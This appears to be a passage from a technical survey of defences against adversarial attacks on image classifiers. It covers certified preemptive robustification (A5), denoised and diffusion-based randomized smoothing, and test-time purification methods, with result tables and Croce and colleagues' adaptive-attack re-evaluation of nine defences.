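All these versions start from a classifier that has undergone certified training, which lowers the classifier's own worst-case cross-entropy. The table compares that classifier with A5. Each pair of figures gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

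| Pictures | Attacker's budget | Defender's budget | Certified training alone | A5/R | A5/RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 0.3 | 98.6 / 90.0 | 98.7 / 98.0 | 99.1 / 98.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 0.3 | 84.9 / 77.1 | 85.7 / 84.3 | 88.6 / 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 45.4 / 32.9 | 46.8 / 38.1 | 49.3 / 40.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 32/255 | 45.4 / 32.9 | 48.3 / 42.6 | 58.4 / 54.5 |
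| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 16/255 | 24.7 / 15.2 | – | 28.5 / 21.5 |

Certified and clean accuracy both rose in every comparison. Frosio and Kautz acknowledge that the comparison is partly unfair, because certified training alone doesn't let the defender move first. Their digit classifier was also a little weak, reaching 90.0% certified accuracy where the original work on CROWN-IBP reported 93.0%, but the gain on digits is still large.

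The CIFAR-10 results depend heavily on the defender's budget. The best version reached 64.7% accuracy on clean pictures and 57.2% certified accuracy, but the robustifier could change each brightness value four times as much as the attacker. With equal budgets, certified accuracy rose by between five and eight points. The starting classifier also got fewer than half of the clean pictures right, so it had little practical value.

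Training the classifier further doesn't explain the improvement in A5/RC. When Frosio and Kautz trained it for longer in the same way but set the defender's budget to zero, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 29.4%, below the 32.9% it started from.

These results are also much less uncertain than a score under attack alone, because the true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. For A5/R with equal budgets on CIFAR-10, these are 38.1% and 38.6%, so the true figure is known to within half a point. The gap is wider for the best version of A5/RC, at 57.2% certified and 62.9% under AutoAttack.

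### What the robustifier learns to do

On digits, the robustifier reached 98.0% certified accuracy without the label, compared with 96.6% for A5/O, which uses the label. A5/O should do at least as well if it works perfectly, because it can make every change that the robustifier can. Its picture-by-picture search for a perturbation must have stopped at poor solutions.

The sizes of the changes on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. With a budget of 8/255, A5/O typically changed a brightness value by about 2.6/255, judging by the picture quality that Frosio and Kautz report, and the robustifier by about 7.8/255. A5/O altered isolated pixels, while the robustifier raised contrast and colour saturation over whole areas. A5/O still reached slightly higher certified accuracy than the robustifier, 40.4% against 38.1%, so knowing the label can make up for a poor search.

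The robustifiers were small. The one for digits has two layers and about 1,100 weights, and it changes each pixel based only on the 7 by 7 pixel window around it. The one for CIFAR-10 uses 13 by 13 windows. They seem to have learned general rules, such as sharpening edges, which move most pictures away from the boundaries between classes. They probably don't recognise the object and mark its class, because each pixel's change depends on only part of the picture.

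A larger robustifier could in principle do much more. It works on clean pictures, so it doesn't have to be robust itself and needn't lose clean accuracy as robust networks usually do. If it could recognise the object as well as an ordinary classifier does, it could encode the class in the picture in a form that a robust classifier can still recognise under attack. With the true class supplied, A5/O reached 81.9% clean and 74.9% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, while A5/RC reached 28.5% and 21.5%, which gives an idea of the possible gain. A5/RC's loss was still falling after three days of training, but Frosio and Kautz doubt that training time was the only problem. They found patterns specific to each class in the perturbations from A5/O, and suspect that a general rule is hard to learn for this classifier.

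### Designing letters that resist attack

The last two versions of A5 apply the defence earlier, when an object is made. A5/P changes the shapes of 62 printed characters, and A5/PC does the same while also training the classifier. The attacker alters the picture of a character after a camera or scanner captures it.

The defender can't know in advance how a character will look in the picture. Each training step therefore simulates the capture, with random shifts, small rotations, changes of perspective, blur, noise and changes of colour, and computes the worst-case loss around the result. The gradient then flows back through the simulated capture to the shape of the character. At an attacker's budget of 0.1, the results in per cent were:

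| | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, ordinary characters | 99.1 | 0 |
| Certified training, ordinary characters | 96.2 | 86.2 |
| A5/P: new characters | 96.9 | 88.2 |
| A5/PC: new characters, classifier trained with them | 99.3 | 95.8 |

New characters alone helped only a little. Training the classifier with them removed the loss of clean accuracy and cut the share of pictures without a proof by more than two thirds. Each proof covers every attack on one simulated picture, but not every way of photographing the character. Frosio and Kautz did not test attacks on the printed object itself, such as a sticker.

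### The conditions behind the proof

A5 has to run where the attacker can't interfere, for example inside a phone before it sends a photograph to a server. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the robustifier and the classifier, as long as the attacker can't alter the picture before the robustifier receives it.

The classifier also has to be fairly robust already. With an ordinary digit classifier, A5/R gave no certified accuracy, even when the defender could change each pixel by 0.4 and the attacker by only 0.1. AutoAttack reduced the actual accuracy to 24%, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Classifiers trained for budgets of 0.1 or 0.2 also gave no proofs against an attacker with a budget of 0.3. This is probably because a picture can be safe only if the classifier gives the same answer for every change the attacker could make to it, and a fragile classifier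 has hardly any such pictures within the defender's reach.

Wang and colleagues found the same limit without using bounds. Their preemptive defence raised a robust classifier's accuracy under PGD from 60.2% to 78.7% on CIFAR-10, but an ordinary classifier's only from 0.0% to 0.4%.

Joint training can make up for a starting classifier with weak robustness training, but not for one with none. A5/RC reached 98.6% certified accuracy against attacks of 0.3 when it started from a digit classifier trained for a budget of 0.1. When it started from an ordinary classifier, it reached only 11.3%, about what a system would score by giving the same answer for every digit.

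A robustifier is also tied to its classifier. Frosio and Kautz left open whether it would protect a different one. Wang and colleagues tried A5 on CIFAR-10 with a large adversarially trained classifier and found no benefit. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.7% with A5 and 74.0% without it. In their setting the defender has no access to the classifier in use, so the robustifier had probably learned to protect a different classifier.

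The proof also depends on where the attack starts, because it covers only pictures within the attacker's budget of the *robustified* picture. Suppose the robustifier moves each value by up to 32/255 and the attacker has a budget of 8/255. An attacker who could undo the robustifier's change and then attack would end up within 8/255 of the original photograph but up to 40/255 from the robustified one, and the proof doesn't extend that far. To a person, the result would look as close to the original as any other adversarial example. The reversal tests by Wang and colleagues did not include A5, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could undo its changes.

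A proof guarantees less in daily use than certified accuracy may suggest, because testers measure certified accuracy on pictures whose true class they know. For an unlabelled photograph, a proof can show only that no allowed attack will change the classifier's answer, which may already be wrong.

### Proofs for pictures that an attacker has already altered

A purifier can also come with a proof if it is combined with random noise and a vote. The method builds on randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

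Suppose 90% of the noisy copies come out as cat. Shifting the picture slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and most copies that could arise from the new position could also have arisen from the old one. The share of votes for cat can therefore fall only gradually. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the share of the winning class and $p_B$ the share of the runner-up, the answer stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

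$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma=0.25$ and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is $0.125\times(1.28+1.28)=0.32$. If either the clean picture or the attacked one has a radius of 0.32, an attack shorter than that can't have changed the answer.

The theorem holds for any classifier, but an ordinary one is so inaccurate on noisy pictures that the winning class gets only a small share of the predictions, and the certified radius is too small to be useful. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a trained denoiser in front of a frozen classifier. The denoiser has to remove only the noise that the defender added, not the attack. This is much easier, because the defender knows what the noise is like and the attacker can't choose it.

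They tried two losses for the denoiser $g$. One is the pixel distance between the denoised picture and the original. The other, the *stability* loss, compares the classifier's output on the denoised picture with its own answer on the clean one:

$$L_{\text{stab}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(g(x+\eta)),\,c(x)\big)\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The stability loss gave higher certified accuracy, although the denoised images had strange artefacts. This loss resembles the one used for HGD, but here the proof covers the denoiser and the classifier together, so it holds even if an attacker knows both.

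The stability loss needs gradients through the classifier. Where the defender has no access to them, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser with other classifiers as substitutes. The last row of the table shows a later version by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, which replaces the trained denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model. Certified accuracy is for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, and all figures are in per cent:

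| | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote only, ordinary classifier | 12 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Denoiser trained with the classifier in use | 60 | 33 | 62 | 41 |
| Denoiser trained with substitutes | 56 | 31 | 68 | 20 |
| Vote only, classifier trained on noisy pictures | 70 | 52 | 77 | 45 |
| Diffusion model, larger ordinary classifier | 82.8 | 71.1 | 88.1 | 63.0 |

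Salman and colleagues also put denoisers in front of image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose networks are secret. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the denoisers raised certified accuracy for all four services. To save money, the team used only 100 noisy copies of each picture. At the usual confidence level of 99.9%, even a unanimous vote of 100 copies shows only that the true share of copies given that label is above about 93%, so with $\sigma=0.25$ the certified radius can't exceed 0.37. With 10,000 copies the limit is about 0.80. These certificates are statistical and have a small chance of error for each picture, unlike the bounds in A5, which are certain.

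Certified accuracies for Euclidean changes can't be compared directly with those for A5. A budget of 8/255 for each value of a CIFAR-10 picture allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.74, far more than a Euclidean budget of 0.5. On ImageNet, a Euclidean change of 0.5 spread evenly over all the values changes each by about a third of one brightness level.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini and colleagues didn't train any models for their main result. Diffusion models already learn to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, so the defender only has to give the model the noise level and scale the picture to match. The model makes a single estimate of the clean picture, and an ordinary classifier labels that estimate.

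A single estimate usually worked better than removing the noise in many small steps. Each step adds fresh noise and then fills in detail, which makes the picture realistic but sometimes changes what it shows. A single estimate is blurry but mostly faithful. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise found that the randomness added by extra denoising steps lowered clean accuracy. The randomness seems to be the problem. When Carlini and colleagues tried a method that takes many steps without adding noise, accuracy on heavily noised CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 35.8% to 53.8% for one classifier.

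Part of the improvement came from better classifiers. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the table was trained on a much larger set of images. One trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 55.7% certified accuracy instead of 63.0%, still well above the 41% for denoised smoothing. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped. At $\sigma=0.5$, the classifier reached 60.1% accuracy with a diffusion model trained only at that level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

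The approach gets weaker as the radius grows, because a larger radius requires more noise. At a Euclidean radius of 3 on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 13.1%, while several methods that train a special classifier had exceeded 20%. Clean accuracy at that noise level was 60.0%, compared with 88.6% for the classifier alone. A certified purifier therefore lowers a frozen classifier's clean accuracy, as an adversarially trained purifier also does.

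Certification is also slow. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 picture, which takes about two minutes per picture at their reported speed of 825 copies a second. Classifying a picture without certifying it takes far fewer copies, but it still requires several passes through both networks.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace much of the remaining loss to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. If the true noise is $\sigma\eta$ and the model estimates it as $\sigma\hat\eta$, the classifier receives

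$$\hat x = x+\sigma(\eta-\hat\eta),$$

which may look unlike anything in its training data. They search for noise that makes the denoised picture as confusing as possible, using gradient steps much like those of PGD, and train the classifier on the results. This is adversarial training against the denoiser's mistakes, with no attacker involved.

On ImageNet, certified accuracy at length 0.5 was 62% with an unchanged classifier, 68% after training on randomly noised and denoised pictures, and 74% with their method. At length 3 the figures were 13%, 22% and 29%. They certified only 100 pictures, so each figure has a margin of error of up to about ten points, but their method also scored highest at every other length they tested. The drawback is that the classifier no longer stays frozen. *DiffSmooth* (2023) had already placed a diffusion model in front of classifiers trained for smoothing.

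A defender who has the picture before the attacker can combine the two approaches. In 2021, Moon and colleagues altered pictures to suit a smoothed classifier and then computed the certified radius around each altered picture. Certified accuracy rose from 55.6% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean length of 0.5, and from 12.7% to 27.9% on ImageNet at length 3. These results came two years before A5, which Frosio and Kautz describe as the first certified preemptive defence. A5 uses the bound itself as the training loss, while Moon and colleagues searched for alterations with ordinary attack methods and then checked how much they could prove.

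## Can the classifier's own uncertainty guide the perturbation?

A defender who receives a picture doesn't know its true class. Most of the purifiers described so far avoid this problem by training a network in advance, when labels or clean originals are available. Other defences search for a helpful change when the picture arrives, using gradient steps like those of PGD. The search needs an objective that the defender can compute without a label, and most of these defences base it on the classifier's output.

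### Four objectives that need no label

The simplest choice is to treat the classifier's answer as the label. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, do this with what they call the anti-adversary layer. Write $\hat y(x)$ for the class that the classifier $f$ predicts for the incoming picture $x$. The layer looks for the change

$$\gamma=\arg\min_{\zeta}\;\ell\big(f(x+\zeta),\hat y(x)\big),$$

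and the classifier then labels $x+\gamma$. The search starts from no change and takes two steps of 0.15, each in the direction that raises confidence in the predicted class. It has no stated budget. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, two such steps can move a value by 0.30, almost ten times an attack budget of 8/255.

The anti-adversary layer and the method of Moon and colleagues both strengthen the classifier's own answer, but only the layer acts after the attacker. In the three-pixel example, the defender lost when acting in that order. Alfarra and colleagues point out that their layer leaves correct answers unchanged, so it doesn't reduce clean accuracy. By the same reasoning, it doesn't correct wrong answers.

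Alfarra and colleagues analyze attackers who can only send pictures to the system and read its output. One such attack, SimBA, tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. They prove that the layer increases the number of tries SimBA needs, and that SimBA never succeeds if the layer's steps are at least as large as the attacker's. The proof assumes that the layer moves along the same random direction the attacker is trying. In their experiments with AutoAttack, the layer raised the accuracy of five robust classifiers by an average of 19% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on CIFAR-100.

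Hedge Defense, by Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, raises the loss for all $C$ classes at once:

$$x_{\text{hed}}=\arg\max_{\|x''-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon_D}\;\sum_{c=1}^{C}\ell\big(f(x''),c\big).$$

The method starts from a random point within a defender's budget of 8/255 and takes 20 steps of 4/255, bringing the image back within the budget after each one.

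Wu and colleagues argue that attacking every class, including the true one, still favors the true class because adversarial training makes the loss flatter around it than around the wrong classes. The same steps therefore weaken the wrong classes more, and since the probabilities must add up to one, the true class gains what the wrong classes lose.

The summed loss also measures how far the prediction $p$ is from the uniform prediction $u$, which gives every class the same probability:

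$$\sum_{c=1}^{C}-\ln p_c = C\ln C + C\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p).$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions are equal and grows as they differ more. With three classes, the sum is 3.30 for equal probabilities, 4.27 for the clean cat picture (0.70, 0.20 and 0.10) and 6.10 for the attacked one (0.05, 0.90 and 0.05). The objective is therefore higher for any sharp prediction, including a wrong one. For a two-class linear classifier like the three-pixel one, the sum depends only on how far the score is from zero. Gradient steps from the attacked picture's score of −0.15 would lower it further, as the anti-adversary layer does. Hedge Defense can do better only if the network's loss is actually steeper for the wrong classes.

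Wu and colleagues raised the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 classifier they tested from 66.2% to 72.7% under AutoAttack, with the attacks computed against the classifier alone. Its clean accuracy fell by half a point, to 90.6%.

Dent, short for defensive entropy minimization, lowers the prediction entropy. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, designed it to adjust the classifier as well as the picture. With $b_\Sigma$ for a blur of adjustable strength and $\Delta$ for a temporary change to some of the classifier's weights $\theta$, the objective is

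$$\min_{\Sigma,\Delta}\;H\big(f_{\theta+\Delta}(b_\Sigma(x))\big).$$

The adjustable weights belong to the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using their mean and variance. For each batch of 128 pictures, Dent re-estimates those means and variances and takes gradient steps that lower the entropy. It then labels the batch and resets everything before the next one. On CIFAR-10, one robust classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.5% to 74.7%. A version that adjusts the weights separately for each picture reached 82.3%.

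Wang and colleagues argue that Dent has an advantage because it responds after the attacker, whose gradient is therefore always out of date. But responding last helps only if the defense has information that the classifier doesn't use. Dent gets some from the other pictures in the batch, which also makes its answer for one picture depend on the others. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this dependence by mixing attacked and clean pictures.

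AID-Purifier gets its extra information from training. Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021), in *AID-Purifier*, train a small discriminator $D$ to estimate the probability that someone has attacked a picture. Its inputs are the outputs of two layers of the frozen classifier, one nearer the picture and one nearer the scores. The training attacks come from PGD. Each training picture is a random blend of a clean picture and an attacked one, with a label blended in the same proportion, so that the discriminator also learns to grade partial attacks. When a picture arrives, the defence takes about ten gradient steps towards a lower estimate:

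$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_D}\;D\big(h_{\text{low}}(x+\delta),\,h_{\text{high}}(x+\delta)\big).$$

This is the only one of the four defences that trains a network, and that network only scores pictures; it doesn't produce the change. All four run a new optimisation when used, Dent for each batch and the others for each picture.

Hwang and colleagues reported that AID-Purifier slightly raised the robust accuracy of classifiers trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, from 51.6% to 52.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.4% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100. The gain was much larger on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where robust accuracy rose from 22.6% to 49.9%. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, AID-Purifier reached only 1.4%.

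### How sure is a classifier about an attacked picture?

Wu and colleagues give another reason for moving predictions away from uniform. They write that attacks usually produce low-confidence predictions, so a sharper prediction should be closer to the classifier's prediction for the clean picture.

Ma, Fu and colleagues reported the opposite in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (July 2025). They sorted pictures by prediction entropy and computed the error rate at each level. For clean pictures, the error rate rose with entropy. For pictures attacked with PGD, it was high even where entropy was lowest, so the classifier was often confident and wrong. They call this pattern the *low-entropy prior*. Across several attacks and two budgets, they also found that pictures with a higher loss tended to have lower entropy. The second finding is partly expected,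 because a high loss means the true class has almost no probability left, and many attacks push the picture towards a single wrong class.

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because confidence depends on the attack. PGD and FGSM use their perturbation budget to raise the loss as much as they can, which can move a picture far into a wrong class's region. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so they tend to stop near the boundary between classes. Ma and colleagues found that pictures altered by these two attacks had entropies closer to those of clean pictures, and on CIFAR-100 the entropies of attacked and clean pictures overlapped. Adversarial patches, which cover part of a picture with a conspicuous pattern, didn't produce confident errors either. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because one patch has to work on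 many pictures.

The classifier also matters, because Hedge Defense was meant for adversarially trained classifiers. An attacker can change such a classifier's output only so much within the perturbation budget, so many successful attacks probably end close to a decision boundary. By contrast, the undefended classifiers that Ma and colleagues used had little or no robustness, and PGD reduced their accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

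Results from Wu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. They compared Hedge Defense with random noise of the same maximum size, for an ordinary classifier and for one trained with TRADES. FAB is another attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Classifier | Attack | No defence | Random noise | Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
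| Ordinary | DeepFool | 0.8 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| Ordinary | FAB | 0.0 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| TRADES | PGD | 55.8 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| TRADES | DeepFool | 58.2 | 65.5 | 71.3 |
| TRADES | FAB | 53.6 | 69.3 | 74.3 |

With the ordinary classifier, Hedge Defense undid none of the PGD attacks. It undid most of the DeepFool and FAB attacks, but so did random noise. It did better than noise only with the robust classifier, where the difference in steepness should exist.

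A defence cannot safely rely on either pattern, because the attacker can choose between them. An attacker who expects the defender to look for confident errors can add a term to the attack objective that keeps the entropy high.

### Raising the entropy, then lowering it

If the classifier is confidently wrong about an attacked picture, lowering the entropy further strengthens the error. Ma and colleagues therefore raise the entropy first, to move the picture back towards the decision boundary, and lower it afterwards. They call the method REAL and add it to existing purifiers, mainly SOAP, an earlier defence by Shi, Holtz and Mishne.

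SOAP trains the classifier on ordinary classification together with an auxiliary task that needs no labels. In one version, the task is to give the same prediction for two altered copies of a picture, for example rotated ones. When a picture arrives, SOAP changes it to lower the auxiliary loss $A$, in the hope that the classifier will also assign the right class to a picture with a low auxiliary loss.

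REAL adds the entropy $H$ to this loss, with opposite signs in its two stages:

$$L_1=A(x+\delta)-\beta_1 H(x+\delta),\qquad L_2=A(x+\delta)+\beta_2 H(x+\delta),$$

$$\beta_1=0.25\,(1-V)^2,\qquad \beta_2=0.25\,V^2 .$$

Here $H(x+\delta)$ is the entropy of the classifier's prediction for the changed picture, and $V$ is the entropy as a share of its maximum. The attacked cat has $V=0.36$ and the clean one $V=0.73$, so the first stage pushes the attacked picture towards uncertainty with more than five times the weight. The method goes like this:

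1. Compute the auxiliary loss and the entropy. If both are below their averages for clean pictures, leave the picture alone.
2. Otherwise, take a few gradient steps that lower $L_1$, which makes the classifier less sure.
3. Take a few steps that lower $L_2$, which makes it surer again.
4. Stop if the auxiliary loss is now low and either the entropy is low or the predicted class has changed. If not, go back to step 2, for up to five rounds.

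Near a boundary, entropy gives no reason to prefer one side over the other, so the auxiliary task has to supply the direction. A test in which Ma and colleagues added the parts one at a time supports this. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the accuracies in per cent:

| | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 86.4 | 0.2 |
| Entropy steps only | 44.7 | 23.5 |
| Auxiliary task only (SOAP) | 84.1 | 51.4 |
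| Both, one round | 84.2 | 54.4 |
| Both, repeated rounds and adaptive weights | 78.8 | 62.4 |

The entropy steps alone ruined clean accuracy and gave little protection. Adding them to SOAP raised robust accuracy by three points, and repeating the rounds brought most of the remaining gain but lowered clean accuracy by more than five points. The stopping rule may explain part of this loss, because it counts a changed prediction as success. This makes sense for an attacked picture, but if a clean picture was already classified correctly, changing the prediction makes it wrong.

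The gains also don't closely follow the low-entropy prior. If REAL mainly corrected confident errors, it should help most against PGD. Its gain over SOAP was 11.0 points under PGD, 11.9 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose errors are less confident, and 0.1 under AutoAttack.

### Testing nine defences again

All these defences are hard to attack properly because the attacker's gradient has to pass through the defender's optimisation, which may take dozens of steps, and some defences also add randomness. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine of them with attackers who knew everything about the defence except its random numbers.

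They chose the attack to suit each defence, mostly from techniques that already existed:

- *APGD* is a version of PGD that they ran with several different losses and, in some tests, many restarts.
- *BPDA* (backward pass differentiable approximation) runs the defence normally but replaces the gradient of any awkward part with that of a simpler function, often one that copies its input.
- *EoT* (expectation over transformation) is the averaging over random draws that Lin, Li and colleagues used to test AToP.
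- *RayS* needs no gradients or confidence scores, only the predicted class.
- A *transfer attack* computes the change on one system, such as the classifier alone, and applies it to another.

Besides the anti-adversary layer, Hedge Defense, AID-Purifier and SOAP, the tests covered five methods. ADP adds random noise to a picture, then removes the noise with a generative network. A method by Mao and colleagues, listed below as contrastive reversal, changes a picture until an auxiliary network scores altered copies of it as similar to one another. ATLD+ takes a single step guided by a discriminator. The last two work inside the classifier. SODEF adds a layer whose output settles towards stable states, and closed-loop control corrects the signals between layers.

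The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, at a budget of 8/255 except for closed-loop control, which was tested at 2/255. The reported figures are those Croce and colleagues list. Their figure for Hedge Defense is lower than the 72.7% mentioned above, and their figure for closed-loop control comes from their own reproduction of the original test.

| Defence | Reported | Re-test | Classifier alone | Computing time |
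|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Contrastive reversal | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| SODEF | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| ATLD+ | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| ADP | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| SOAP | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |

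None of the five defences in the top rows, which started from a robust classifier, improved on it, and four scored lower than the classifier alone. Croce and colleagues used 1,000 test pictures in most of these comparisons, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence of harm, but the results rule out gains of the size originally reported. The four defences in the bottom rows started from classifiers with little or no robustness and raised their accuracy. ADP's improvement from 0% to 33.7% is substantial, but every robust classifier in the table did better on its own. ADP also takes 176 times as long as its classifier alone.

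The anti-adversary layer is the clearest case. Croce and colleagues note that raising confidence in the predicted class can't change the prediction, so the complete system makes the same mistakes as the classifier. The layer only makes the classifier look certain almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and leaves attacks that depend on it without a useful direction. RayS, an attack that ignores confidence, reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the layer. Pictures attacked with APGD on the bare classifier lowered it slightly further, to 63.7% for both systems. Alfarra and colleagues had already observed that such transferred pictures get around the layer. They argued that the worst case may matter little in practice because real attackers often can't see inside a system, but RayS doesn't need to see inside it.

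The reported gains for Hedge Defense came partly from a detail in the AutoAttack software. When AutoAttack fails to fool the classifier, it returns the original picture. Computing the attack on a robust classifier and then applying the results to the defended system therefore means testing mostly on clean pictures. Croce and colleagues measured 69.2% accuracy this way for one classifier with Hedge Defense. Accuracy fell to 65.9% when they instead used the changes with the highest loss, including unsuccessful ones. An attack that took the defence into account lowered it to 61.1%, and counting a picture as lost if either attack succeeded gave the 61.0% in the table. Hedge Defense made almost no difference with two other robust classifiers. Accuracy was 59.2% with and without it for one, and 45.2% with it and 45.0% without it for the other. Wu and colleagues hadn't released their code, so Croce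 and colleagues tested a reconstruction based on the paper.

The original evaluation of ADP used BPDA and treated the whole purification as if it copied its input. This was unnecessary because ADP consists of ordinary network passes with usable gradients. Croce and colleagues computed the true gradient, averaged it over 200 random draws, and halved the reported accuracy in only ten steps. For SOAP, they instead averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images that the purification produces, to push every one of them towards a wrong class.

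AID-Purifier looked helpful as long as the attacks targeted the classifier alone, and lost its advantage on the two CIFAR sets when they targeted the whole system. The budget is 8/255 for those sets and 12/255 for SVHN:

| | Classifier alone | AID-Purifier, transfer attack | AID-Purifier, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 18.2 |
| SVHN | 10.5 | 62.0 | 29.1 |

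SVHN is still an exception in the re-test, although a longer attack with ten restarts reduced robust accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0%. The SVHN classifier was unusually weak to begin with. Croce and colleagues say standard adversarial training can reach over 40% robust accuracy on SVHN, so AID-Purifier made up only part of the shortfall. Hwang and colleagues had tried their own adaptive attack, which combined the classification loss with the discriminator's output. It did no more damage than attacks that ignored the purifier, so it was probably poorly optimised.

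Dent was not among the nine. Croce and colleagues refer readers to a study by Chen, Wu and colleagues for defences that adapt to many test pictures together. The high scores that Wang and colleagues report for Dent under AutoAttack therefore call for caution, because AutoAttack was designed for classifiers that stay fixed.

Ma and colleagues came closest to replying in 2025, when they reran the attack on SOAP with REAL added. Accuracy rose from 3.6% to 18.7% on a ResNet-18, and from 11.3% to 20.5% on a larger classifier. But 18.7% is still far below the 62.4% that the same method scored under ordinary PGD. The attack may also have been too weak, since it left the larger classifier with 17.2% accuracy even without a defence, while plain PGD had reduced an undefended classifier of that design to 0%. Ma and colleagues say the remaining accuracy comes from alternating between high and low entropy,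 which makes the right gradient direction harder for the attacker to find. If so, a better attack might still find it.

They also combined REAL with ADP and, on the larger classifier, reported at least 92.3% accuracy under every attack they tried, almost the same as on clean pictures. In the same comparison, ADP alone scored 86.1% under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues had already reduced ADP's accuracy to 33.7% with a classifier of the same design, so these attacks can't have been a serious test of either version.

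### Counterattacks for CLIP

CLIP is a model trained on 400 million examples to match pictures to text. It turns each picture or text into a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. This lets it handle sets of classes it never trained on, but it is as easy to attack as other ordinary classifiers.

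Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed a defence that uses neither the predicted class nor the entropy. Their *test-time counterattack*, or TTC, moves the picture so that its embedding ends up as far as possible from where it started. With $e(x)$ for the embedding of the incoming picture, it looks for

$$\delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\big\|e(x+\delta)-e(x)\big\|_2 .$$

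If an attacker has moved the embedding to a bad place, almost any other place may be better. For a clean picture, leaving the original embedding is obviously a risk, so TTC first checks whether the picture looks attacked:

1. Add random noise $n$ of up to 4/255 and compute how far the embedding moves, as a share of its length: $\tau=\|e(x+n)-e(x)\|/\|e(x)\|$.
2. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, stop and classify the noisy picture.
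3. Otherwise, take two or more gradient steps away from the original embedding.
4. Average the changes from all the steps, giving later ones more weight. With two steps, the last one gets 87% of the weight.

The check relies on a pattern that Xing and colleagues call *false stability*. Small random noise moved the embeddings of PGD-attacked pictures less than those of clean pictures, but stronger noise moved them disproportionately far. Wu and colleagues had found attacked pictures fragile under noise, but they studied adversarially trained classifiers, and the effect was clearest for attacks that stop near a decision boundary. PGD on an undefended CLIP pushes pictures much further, as in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

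Xing and colleagues also adapted the anti-adversary layer and Hedge Defense to CLIP. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over 16 image datasets under ten-step PGD. TTC takes two steps in the 1/255 test and five in the 4/255 test, so its clean accuracy differs between them. The last row is PMG-AFT, a form of adversarial training for CLIP, trained with the same budget as the attack.

| | Clean | 1/255 | Clean | 4/255 |
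|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 61.5 | 2.7 | 61.5 | 0.1 |
| Random noise | 61.6 | 3.9 | 61.6 | 0.1 |
| Anti-adversary layer | 57.4 | 12.0 | 57.3 | 0.5 |
| Hedge Defense | 56.6 | 13.8 | 56.6 | 1.2 |
| Flips and crops, averaged | 61.8 | 33.3 | 61.8 | 7.8 |
| TTC | 59.8 | 39.2 | 56.0 | 20.6 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3 | 28.8 | 37.6 | 10.7 |

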